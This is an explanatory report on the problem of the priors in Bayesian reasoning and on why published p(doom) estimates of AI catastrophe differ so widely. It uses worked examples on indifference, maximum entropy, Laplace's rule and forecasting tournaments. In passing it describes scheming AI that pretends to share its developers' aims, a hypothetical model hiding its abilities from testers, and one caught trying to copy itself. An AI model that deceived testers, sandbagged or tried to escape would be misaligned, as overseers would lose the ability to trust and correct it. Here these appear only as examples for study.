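# The problem of the priors and the arbitrariness of p(doom) estimates

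## What a prior is and why p(doom) depends on one

Bayesian reasoning treats a probability as a degree of belief and revises it by a fixed rule in light of new evidence. The rule needs a starting probability, called the prior. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether anyone can choose a prior objectively, a difficulty known as the problem of the priors. It matters most where evidence is scarce or hard to interpret, as it is on the question of whether artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. AI researchers call the probability a person assigns to that outcome their p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

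Estimates of p(doom) reached a wide public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% (Fortune, 2026).

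Hubinger's figure has a clear event and date, but many others are less precise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave two numbers in a single 2023 interview: about 50% for "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and 10 to 20% for an AI takeover in which many or most people die (Fortune, 2023). Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, notes that Hubinger earlier put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. That figure and his "more than 10%" are about different events, so comparing them doesn't show that he became more hopeful.

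Reporters can attach even one person's number to different events. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has long said 10 to 20%. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) gives this as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, while *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) gives it as the chance of societal collapse. In another interview, which Fortune quoted, Hinton's own wording for the event was that "these things will take over".

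A p(doom) is a person's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of either humanity's control over its future or most of its potential. It is precise only when the person states the event and the date. Some people also attach a condition. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say that p(doom) typically refers to extinction within this century, and write p(doom|TAI) for extinction following the arrival of transformative AI, machines that do every economically valuable task better than people. Someone who puts p(doom|TAI) at 20% and the chance of transformative AI arriving this century at 50% has an unconditional p(doom) of about 10%, if no other kind of AI could cause doom.

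Better definitions would narrow the spread of published figures, though probably not by enough. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and the view of Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science". Hinton partly agrees. He had told CNN in August that people who offer such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling", and in October he replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. With Bayes' rule, we can say more exactly what gut feeling contributes to these estimates.

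### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before taking a particular body of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

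Write P(H|E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E. Bayes' theorem states that

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same equation holds for not-H, the claim that the hypothesis is false. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), the awkward term, since few people could say how probable a piece of evidence was overall. What remains is the odds form, which an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* derives for any pair of competing hypotheses:

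**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Two hypothetical forecasters estimate the probability that AI will kill everyone within ten years. The sceptic starts at 0.1% and the pessimist at 20%. A laboratory then announces that its newest model has been hiding its abilities from testers. Both forecasters think there was a 50% chance of such an announcement if the catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it is not, so the likelihood ratio is 10.

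| | Sceptic | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.1% | 20% |
| Prior odds | 1 to 999 | 1 to 4 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 10 |
| Posterior odds | 10 to 999 | 10 to 4 |
| Posterior | about 1% | about 71% |

Both have accepted the same news, agreed about what it means and done the arithmetic correctly. Yet one now thinks the catastrophe is very unlikely, while the other expects it. The gap between their estimates has grown from 20 percentage points to about 70.

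The pessimist's odds were about 250 times the sceptic's before the evidence and still are after it. If the prior odds are A and B and the likelihood ratio is L, then the posterior odds are A × L and B × L, and dividing one by the other cancels L. Further shared evidence also leaves that ratio unchanged, although enough of it can push both percentages so close to 0 or 100 that the difference stops mattering in practice. The sceptic would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 just to reach the pessimist's starting odds. A person whose prior is exactly zero never moves, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

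The example also simplifies by assuming that the forecasters agree on the likelihood ratio, which real forecasters often do not. In textbook cases the hypothesis determines the likelihoods. If a coin has a 60% bias towards heads, the probability of heads on that hypothesis is 0.6 for every forecaster. "AI will kill everyone within ten years" implies no such figure for what a laboratory will find in its tests this year. Forecasters have to judge that probability for themselves, so they can disagree about the likelihoods as well as the prior.

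### The problem of the priors

Neither forecaster has broken a rule of Bayesian reasoning. Bayesians ask first that a person's probabilities be coherent, meaning roughly that none is negative and that the probabilities of a complete set of exclusive alternatives add up to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who is 75% confident that a claim is true and 30% confident that it is false. That person should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Buying both bets costs $105 and returns $100 whatever happens, so the person is certain to lose $5. The sceptic's probabilities (0.1% and 99.9%) and the pessimist's (20% and 80%) each add up to 100%, so both forecasters avoid this loss.

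The problem can now go into premises:

1. Many different priors are coherent.
2. People who start from different priors and update correctly on the same evidence generally reach different posteriors.
3. Nobody has a neutral rule that picks out one coherent prior as the right one.
4. So a person's conclusion is partly a choice, which neither the evidence nor the laws of probability made for them.

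Coherence leaves more open than it may seem. Suppose a naturalist has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Depending on her prior, her probability that the next one will be black may rise, stay the same or even fall, although it seems obvious that it should rise. This is because updating eliminates the possibilities that the evidence contradicts and scales up the probabilities of the rest by a common factor. If she thought one surviving possibility twice as probable as another, she still does. Two of the surviving possibilities are that the first hundred ravens are black and the next is too, and that the first hundred are black and the next is white. Both fit what she has seen equally well, so their relative probability is still the one her prior gave them.

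Likewise, a history in which AI kills everyone in 2033 and one in which it never does could be identical up to today. If so, no observation made so far favours either. Evidence can still change the total probability of catastrophe, because observation has ruled out some histories of catastrophe, and some of safety, that implied a different past. The prior determines the relative weights of the histories that remain.

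Most of the dispute is over the claim that there is no neutral rule for choosing a prior. Subjective Bayesians accept this claim. The strictest of them, such as the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, permit any coherent prior; others add a few constraints, such as a ban on assigning probability 0 or 1 to anything that could turn out either way. If an urn held red and black balls in unknown proportions, they would let a person start with almost any probability that the first ball will be black. According to the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, on this view people's priors come largely from non-rational factors such as free choice, evolution or socialization.

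The standard worry is that any prior is allowed. One reply is that nobody faults deductive logic for not establishing which premises are true, and that Bayesian reasoning is likewise a way to revise degrees of belief from a given starting point, not a way to justify that starting point. This is a reasonable account of what the method is for, but it doesn't help someone who has heard 0.1% from one expert and 20% from another decide whom to believe, since both may have reasoned flawlessly from different priors.

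Objective Bayesians require more of a prior than coherence. In the urn case, they hold that the probability of black must be one half, because someone who knows nothing about the balls has no reason to give an answer that would change if the labels "red" and "black" were swapped. They have proposed general rules such as the principle of indifference and maximum entropy, and a separate tradition favours simpler hypotheses. According to the same earlier edition, however, no objective Bayesian claims to have principles that fix a unique prior in every case. The dispute is therefore about which cases the rules cover and, for p(doom), whether any of them covers a question as messy as the future of AI.

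### What a published p(doom) contains

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a posterior, because it already reflects what he has learned from years of working on AI systems, from his reading and from his colleagues' arguments. Nobody can recover his prior from that number alone, since people with very different priors can arrive at the same p(doom). A p(doom) of exactly 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If the evidence to date has a combined likelihood ratio of 100, the person started at about 0.1%. If the ratio is 10, they started at about 1%. If they found the evidence reassuring on balance, with a ratio of one fifth, they started at about 36%.

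People use the word "prior" in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it both for the probabilities someone holds just before a particular piece of new evidence and for those they hold at the beginning of an inquiry. In the first, everyday sense, last year's p(doom) is the prior for this year's, and its owner can defend it by pointing to the evidence that produced it. But that defence relies on a still earlier prior, and so on back to a view that rests on no evidence about the question at all. The problem of the priors concerns that first view. A forecaster who says "my prior was 5%, and then I saw the new models" has usually reported a recent estimate and left out the view they started from.

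Poor calibration is a different fault. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and only a record of settled forecasts can show whether they are. Huang made this complaint too, in the same interview, when he called the track record of AI doomers "literally horrible". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls the remedy of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for testing expert predictions, which is to forecast something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. Betting fails for a similar reason. Even someone who strongly believes that all human life will end within ten years has no reason to bet on it, because they could not collect if they won. A good record on elections and inflation would not settle the matter either, since two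 people with equally good records could still start at 0.1% and 20% on extinction.

Choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate, is closer to the problem of the priors but still distinct from it. One forecaster may count past technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, and another may count species that met a more capable competitor. Forecasters often arrive at a prior by choosing a class, and that choice can be criticized as arbitrary in much the same way. But even if both forecasters settle on past technologies, they still need a prior over the possible rates of extinction to get a probability. Their record shows no extinctions in some number of cases, which fits a true risk of one in a thousand almost as well as one in a million.

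## Rules for choosing a prior: indifference, maximum entropy and simplicity

Philosophers and statisticians have proposed general rules for choosing a prior. These rules work well for dice and urns, but for a question like AI catastrophe, each rule needs an input that the forecaster has to choose.

### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference gives possibilities equal probability when nothing favours one over another. Each of K possibilities gets 1/K, so someone who knows only that a stranger has a playing card in his pocket gives a probability of 1/52 to its being the four of clubs. Huemer, in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, defends the principle by treating a probability as a measure of how much reason a person has to believe something. If you had more reason to believe A than B, you would have a reason to prefer A. When you have no reason to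 prefer either, you have equal reason to believe each, so their probabilities are equal.

Someone who feels wholly ignorant about AI might list two possibilities, doom and no doom, and give each a probability of 1/2. Someone else with the same knowledge might list three and give each 1/3: AI causes doom, powerful AI arrives and is safe, or powerful AI never arrives. The probability of doom would fall further if the list included more ways to survive, and rise if it included more ways to die.

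Defenders can reply that some lists are clearly better than others. Huemer imagines someone who divides a deck of cards into threes, fours and everything else, and gives the fours a probability of 1/3. This person then splits the fours into clubs and non-clubs, which gives the four of clubs a probability of 1/6. Nobody finds this tempting because the 52 cards are the obvious units, but nobody has a comparable list of basic units for the future of AI.

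Two natural descriptions of the same problem can also give conflicting probabilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. Equal weight on every length gives a probability of 1/2 that the next cube has a side of half a foot or less. But a cube with a half-foot side has a volume of 1/8 of a cubic foot, and the factory's volumes run from 0 to 1 cubic foot, so equal weight on every volume gives the same outcome a probability of 1/8.

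Huemer proposes applying the principle of indifference to whichever quantity explains the other. Suppose Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours, so her average speed is between 50 and 100 miles an hour. Equal weight on durations gives a probability of 1/2 that she took less than an hour and a half, while equal weight on speeds gives 2/3. Her speed explains how long she took, so Huemer's rule gives 2/3. To apply the rule to the cube factory, though, we would have to find out whether the workers set the machine by length or pour in a measured volume of material, and then we would no longer be reasoning from ignorance.

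A similar dispute arises over AI. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. On this argument, a schemer could have almost any goal, while an AI that behaves well for honest reasons needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" possible schemers. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, call this a misuse of indifference and offer a parallel. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. The vast majority of functions that fit those 992 answers get other sums wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should have failed on new sums, but such networks learn to add.

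On Huemer's view, someone could still apply the principle of indifference to an AI's possible goals if those goals explain its behaviour. Belrose and Pope deny that they do, and regard talk of goals as a way of describing patterns of behaviour. So the choice of prior here depends on how neural networks work.

The addition example shows that counting can fail badly when the process is not a random draw, but it doesn't show that training avoids schemers. *Counting arguments in AI safety* is more moderate and treats counts as some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how developers train AI. It suggests that evolution produces legs easily even though hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but nobody knows how easily training produces an AI that won't kill us.

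### Laplace's rule and the choice of a start date

A uniform prior can even make learning impossible. Suppose the naturalist from the previous section gives equal probability to every possible sequence of black and white ravens. After she sees a hundred black ravens, half of the equally probable sequences that remain have a black raven next. Her probability that the next raven is black therefore stays at 1/2, however many she sees. Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, considers this threat of scepticism a more fundamental problem for indifference than the choice of list.

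If she instead gives equal probability to every possible proportion of black ravens, she does learn. After she sees n ravens, all black, her probability that the next is black is (n+1)/(n+2), which is 101/102 after a hundred. This is the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued in 1878 that indifference could not justify the rule, because an equally good way of dividing up the possibilities made induction hopeless. As Stewart and Sterkenburg recount in *Peirce, Pedigree, Probability*, Peirce thought it would make sense to talk about the probability of one arrangement of nature only "if universes were as plenty as blackberries".

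Forecasters use Laplace's rule for events that have never happened. They assume that the event has the same unknown chance every year, and treat every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally probable. After n years without the event, the probability that the next year also passes without it is (n+1)/(n+2), the year after that (n+2)/(n+3), and so on. Multiplying these fractions over m years cancels everything except (n+1)/(n+m+1). The probability that the event happens within those m years is therefore

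**m / (n + m + 1)**

AI became a research field at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, which gives 70 years without an AI catastrophe. Human history goes back about 300,000 years.

| Start of the count | Years without catastrophe | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, late 2022 | 4 | 10/15, or 67% |
| Dartmouth conference, 1956 | 70 | 10/81, or about 12% |
| First humans | 300,000 | 10/300,011, or about 0.003% |

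These figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of the danger. Every row applies the same rule to the same fact, that no AI catastrophe has happened, and only the start date differs. The longest count is hard to take seriously, because a year in the Stone Age did not test whether AI kills people. But a year in the 1960s tested this very little, and someone who discards those years too moves towards the top row.

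Tom Davidson faced the same choices in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) when forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. He deliberately ignored evidence about how close researchers were to building it. With each calendar year since 1956 counted as a trial, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Starting in 1800 instead gave 7%, and starting in 2000 gave 43%. Other definitions of a trial, such as a year of work by one researcher, gave answers from 14% to 71%.

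Davidson traced the problem to the 50% chance that a uniform prior gives the event in its first trial. By this rule, the scientists at Dartmouth should have been 91% confident of AGI within a decade if they counted in years, and 99% confident if they counted in months. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* gives a formula that doesn't depend on the length of a trial, though a forecaster using it must still decide when to start counting.

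Davidson's remedy was to replace the 50% with a value between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a scientific field was explicitly trying to build. With 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 fell to 4%, and the start date mattered much less. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that he dealt with very early start dates by giving less weight to years when the population was small or the economy grew slowly. After averaging over several kinds of trial, he settled on 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

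These repairs are sensible, but they work by adding information, which replaces an implausible assumption with the forecaster's judgement about the very risk being estimated. Davidson acknowledged that his first-trial figures were subjective and thought others could reasonably disagree with them by a factor of three or more. In the count from 1956, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 would lower the estimate for an AI catastrophe from 12% to about 2.6%, and 1 in 1,000 would lower it to 0.9%.

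### Maximum entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes extended indifference to cases where a person knows something, but not enough to fix every probability. His rule uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

**H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)**

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. The maximum entropy rule is to adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know. Its defenders argue that any more concentrated distribution would favour some outcomes without evidence.

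Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* reproduces a problem that Jaynes posed in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962. Someone has tossed a die many times and tells you only that the average was 4.5. A fair die would average 3.5. What probability should you give each face on the next toss? Maximum entropy makes each number about 1.45 times as probable as the next lower number, as the middle column shows. Giving 4 and 5 a probability of one half each would also fit the average, but it would rule out a 6 for no reason.

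| Face | Six outcomes | Seven outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 24.0% | 17.0% |
| 6 | 34.8% | 42.0% |

The right-hand column is for an observer who also notes which way the rows of dots run when the die shows a 6, and so lists two kinds of 6. The probability of a 6 rises by seven points, even though the die and its average are the same. MIT's course notes *Principle of Maximum Entropy* explain that the user has to identify the possible states before applying the rule. If the only constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1, the rule gives every state on the list the same probability, and the probability of doom is again 1/2 or 1/3, depending on whether the list has two states or three.

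Anyone using maximum entropy must also choose the constraints. Two tosses that land 4 and 5 also average 4.5, but they are hardly a reason to think a die is loaded. *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* makes the general point that someone who has seen results with a certain average need not expect the same average in future. How far to trust the sample is a separate judgement, which an ordinary Bayesian would make with a prior. What people know about AI, including test results and the history of technology, does not come as an average that a distribution has to match.

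Jaynes's best reply was to add requirements of invariance. If two people face the same problem and differ only in something irrelevant, such as their units of measurement, they should assign the same probabilities. For a positive quantity of unknown size, this means giving equal weight to equal ratios, so that the range from 1 to 2 gets as much probability as the range from 2 to 4. The probability that Sue's journey took less than an hour and a half is then 58%, whether we start from her speed or her time.

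The same requirement gives the same probabilities in the cube factory whether you use length or volume, because doubling a side always multiplies the volume by eight. But the factory has no minimum cube size, and there are infinitely many halvings between one foot and zero, so the weights add up to infinity instead of 1. Statisticians sometimes use such priors, which they call improper, but *The Bayesian Way* (2025) warns that they must then check that the posterior adds up to 1. Setting a minimum size avoids this problem, but the probabilities then depend on the minimum chosen. With a minimum side of three inches, the probability of a side of half a foot or less is 1/2; with a minimum of three quarters of an inch, it is 3/4.

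Invariance helps when a problem has a real symmetry, as with the urn of red and black balls. Swapping "AI kills everyone" with "AI does not kill everyone" produces a different problem, and no change of units converts one into the other.

### Simplicity

Equal probabilities cannot work for an infinite list of hypotheses, because any positive probability given to each would make the total exceed 1. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American computer scientist, proposed giving more complex hypotheses less weight. He represented each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the observations it predicts, and gave a program L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so every extra bit halves the weight.

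A prior that favours shorter programs lets people learn from experience. "All ravens are black" makes a shorter program than "the first hundred ravens are black and the rest are white", which needs extra code for the switch. Both hypotheses fit a hundred black ravens equally well, so the shorter one remains more probable. Coherence alone doesn't guarantee this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some coherent priors favour simpler hypotheses and others do not.

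However, the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A theorem limits this dependence: for any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that the shortest program for any given output is at most c bits longer in one language than in the other. This is because a program written in one language can run in the other with a translator placed in front of it. The constant is the length of the translator, which stays the same however complicated the hypothesis is. Defenders conclude that the choice of language can make only a fixed difference, which enough data will outweigh.

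But that fixed amount goes in an exponent, so a small difference in program length can change the prior odds a lot. Suppose two hypotheses have equally long programs in one language, so that their prior odds are 1 to 1. If one of the programs is 10 bits shorter in another language, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and that hypothesis's probability relative to its rival rises from 50% to 99.9%. The sceptic and the pessimist of the previous section differ by a factor of about 250, which is about eight bits. A translator is usually much longer than that, so the theorem allows priors based on two sensible languages to differ this much, though it doesn't imply that they will.

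Choosing the simplest language doesn't solve the problem, because ranking languages by simplicity requires a language in which to describe them. Belrose and Pope add that a short description makes a hypothesis probable only if the language already gives short descriptions to probable hypotheses. No program can find the shortest program for every output, so anyone who applies Solomonoff's rule to a real question also has to guess.

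The length of an English sentence such as "AI takes over" is a poor guide to how simple the hypothesis is in Solomonoff's sense, which depends on the length of programs. His weights belong to programs that reproduce everything observed so far and then continue. The prior probability of an AI takeover is the combined weight of the programs whose continuations include one, and nobody can calculate that total. Adding detail to a hypothesis cannot raise its probability, so a takeover in 2031 by means of an engineered virus is at most as probable as a takeover of any kind, even though it is easier to picture.

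People on both sides can therefore argue that their view is simpler. One may say that doom requires many things to go wrong, while another may say that survival requires an AI with unusually specific goals. In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one reader proposes drawing an AI's goals at random from strings of bits, favouring shorter strings, and argues that any particular goal would then be very improbable. The author replies that no single encoding of goals is privileged.

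### Judging priors by their reliability

All these rules are attempts to justify a prior by reflection, before looking at the world. Beddor instead proposes that a prior is justified only if it is accurate enough on average across situations relevantly similar to the person's own, whether or not the person can tell that it is.

One way to score the accuracy of a probability c is to give it 1 − (1 − c)² if the claim is true and 1 − c² if it is false. Suppose there are two relevantly similar situations and it rains in one of them. A prior of 0.9 for rain scores 0.99 where it rains and 0.19 where it doesn't, an average of 0.59. A prior of 0.2 averages 0.66, and 0.5 does best, with 0.75. In general, the best prior equals the share of relevantly similar situations in which the claim is true. If AI destroys humanity in one in ten of the worlds relevantly similar to ours, the best prior is 10%.

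Beddor's standard explains what is wrong with a person who is coherent but certain that the moon is made of green cheese, since that prior scores very badly in any world like ours. It also means that there could be a fact about whether the sceptic's prior is better than the pessimist's. But Beddor leaves open which worlds count as relevantly similar. They might be those closest to ours, or those in which conditions are normal for forming beliefs. Even if the forecasters settled that, they would still disagree about the share of such worlds in which AI kills everyone, so they could apply the standard only if they already knew most of the answer.

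Another tradition rejects the demand to justify priors. Stewart and Sterkenburg trace it to Peirce, who held that inquiry has to start from whatever a person actually believes, and to the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that people need reasons for changing their beliefs but not for the beliefs they already have. Peirce did not apply this view to probabilities. He imagined having survival figures for Englishmen who moved to Madeira and for consumptives who did so, but none for consumptive Englishmen. He concluded that in such a case "we know not what to believe", and by that standard nobody should offer a p(doom).

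On Levi's view, the sceptic may keep 0.1% and the pessimist 20% until one of them finds a reason to change. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern subjective Bayesianism, thought that evidence would often provide such a reason, and that "a sufficiently revealing experiment" could largely eliminate the effects of different starting opinions.

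## Whether evidence makes the prior stop mattering

Savage's remark points to the best-known subjective reply to the problem of the priors, which is that people are free to start with different priors because shared evidence will bring their views together. Statisticians call this washing out. It happens reliably when people can observe the same kind of event many times, which they can't do with human extinction. In two studies, months of argument barely narrowed forecasters' disagreement about extinction.

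### How a prior washes out

Two researchers, Ana and Ben, want to know how often a new AI model cheats on coding tasks. Each starts with a beta distribution, which spreads probability over every rate from 0 to 100%. Its two numbers work like imaginary past results. Ana's prior is Beta(1,1), as if she had already seen one run with cheating and one without. It treats every rate as equally probable, and it is the prior behind Laplace's rule. Ben's is Beta(1,99), as if he had seen one run with cheating and 99 without. After n real runs, k of them with cheating, a person who started from Beta(a,b) estimates the rate as

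**(a + k) / (a + b + n)**

| Evidence so far | Ana, Beta(1,1) | Ben, Beta(1,99) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1% |
| 5 runs, none with cheating | 14% | 1% |
| 100 runs, 30 with cheating | 30% | 16% |
| 1,000 runs, 300 with cheating | 30% | 27% |

After five runs, Ana's estimate is still 15 times Ben's, although they have seen the same results. After a thousand runs, Ben's 100 imaginary runs make up only a small part of his total, and his estimate is within three percentage points of hers.

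Under Bayes' rule, Ana's and Ben's odds on any two particular rates still differ by the same factor as at the start. Ben began by thinking a rate near 20% about 480,000 times as probable as one near 30%, while Ana thought them equally probable. The thousand runs favour 30% over 20% by a factor of about 1.7 trillion, so the odds in favour of 30% are now about 3.5 million to 1 for Ben and 1.7 trillion to 1 for Ana. Ana and Ben are both practically certain of 30% over 20%, so the difference between their odds no longer matters.

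### The merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Suppose two people watch the same endless stream of observations, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible. Then each should be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event will shrink towards zero, as QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains. *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) describes such people as rational and "not too opinionated".

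The condition is stronger than it sounds. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot imagines someone who starts out certain that a coin is fair. This person stays certain even if the coin lands heads every time, because they gave every other hypothesis a probability of zero at the start. A second person might be certain that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any particular sequence of ten tosses is possible. But over an endless run, the first is certain that half the tosses will be heads and the second that 60% will, so each rules out what the other expects, and they never agree on the probability that the next toss will land heads.

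The theorem is also about forecasts of observations. For people to agree on the hypotheses behind the observations, they must agree on how probable each hypothesis makes the observations, and the observations must be enough to distinguish the hypotheses. In Belot's example, someone tries to work out the denomination of a fair coin from a record of heads and tails, which more tosses would never help them do.

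Shaffer (2008) objects that wide groups of people have probably never shared the beliefs about what is possible that convergence requires, so any real convergence happens only within narrow groups. The same could be true of disagreements about AI. Someone who is certain that a machine cannot have goals of its own has ruled out many accounts of AI takeover, and their opinions will not converge with those of someone who takes these accounts seriously.

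Even when the conditions hold, the theorem gives no bound on how much evidence is needed. Suppose Ben's colleague also starts at 1%, but holds that view much more firmly, with a prior of Beta(100, 9,900). After the same thousand runs, in which the model cheated 300 times, the colleague's estimate is only 3.6%. The evidence will eventually outweigh this prior too, but that will take tens of thousands of runs.

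Another worry is that each person's certainty about merging comes from their own prior. Someone who is sure that the coin is fair is also sure that their forecasts will turn out well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology*, Belot argues that such theorems require a kind of arrogance, because they make people fully confident of succeeding at tasks where failure is typical.

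*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) proposes making convergence to the truth a basic requirement on priors instead of something to hope for afterwards. That would exclude the person who can never stop believing the coin is fair. It would not help much with p(doom), since priors of 0.1% and 20% could both converge to the truth given enough of the right evidence.

People who disagree about likelihoods can even move apart on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters both give AI catastrophe a 10% probability, and then a laboratory reports that it shut down a model after catching it trying to copy itself. One thinks such a report is four times as probable if catastrophe is coming, because it means models will try to escape. The other thinks it is four times as probable if catastrophe is not coming, because it means safety testing works. The first forecaster rises to 31% and the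 second falls to 3%.

They had the same prior in the narrow sense that they began with the same probability of catastrophe. But a prior in the wider sense also includes a person's views about what each hypothesis predicts, since those too are held before the evidence comes in, and theirs differed. Differences between priors wash out only if people agree at least on what each hypothesis predicts.

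### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Ana and Ben had a thousand runs to learn from, but the only direct record a p(doom) forecaster can ever have is of years in which AI didn't kill everyone, because nobody would be left to update if it did.

Such a record of safe years is weak evidence. If a pessimist puts the risk at 2% a year and a sceptic puts it at 0.01%, each safe year is slightly more probable on the sceptic's view, but ten of them favour that view by a factor of only about 1.2. It would take about 260 safe years to favour it by a factor of 200, and by then a forecast for this century would be long out of date.

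Forecasters therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They can break the path to catastrophe into parts that people can observe repeatedly, such as how often models deceive their testers, whether models can obtain money and computing power, and how quickly companies fix the faults they find. On questions like these, enough evidence can outweigh the prior. Near misses would also help, because they would test several parts at once.

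The difficulty is inferring the risk of extinction from these observations. Ana and Ben may agree that the model cheats 30% of the time. If Ana thinks a world with such models has a 50% chance of extinction and Ben thinks it has a 0.5% chance, their agreement about cheating does not bring their estimates of the risk any closer. No series of tests measures that chance, so they have to judge it, and their judgements may depend on the same general outlook that produced their priors.

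### What happened when forecasters argued

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on various threats to humanity or superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on short-range questions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Their odds differ by a factor of about eight. Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

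Perhaps the participants had not argued enough. Some complained that the written discussions were slow and hard to follow, and about half of the experts dropped out. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive attempt in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, for an eight-week adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants met in pairs for video calls and had to summarize each other's views, which both groups could do well by the end.

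The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In odds, the gap narrowed from a factor of about 330 to about 200, close to the gap between the hypothetical pessimist and sceptic at the start of this report. Some of this small change was unrelated to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release.

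The organizers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the original gap says little about forecasters in general. The striking result is how little of it closed. The gap was also much smaller for other events:

| Event caused by AI | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | about 200 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | about 47 |
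| Any of a wider set of very bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | about 7 |
| Any of that wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | about 1.6 |

The wider set includes extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. Both groups therefore thought AI could well go very badly at some point. They disagreed mainly about how soon it would happen and whether anyone would survive. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

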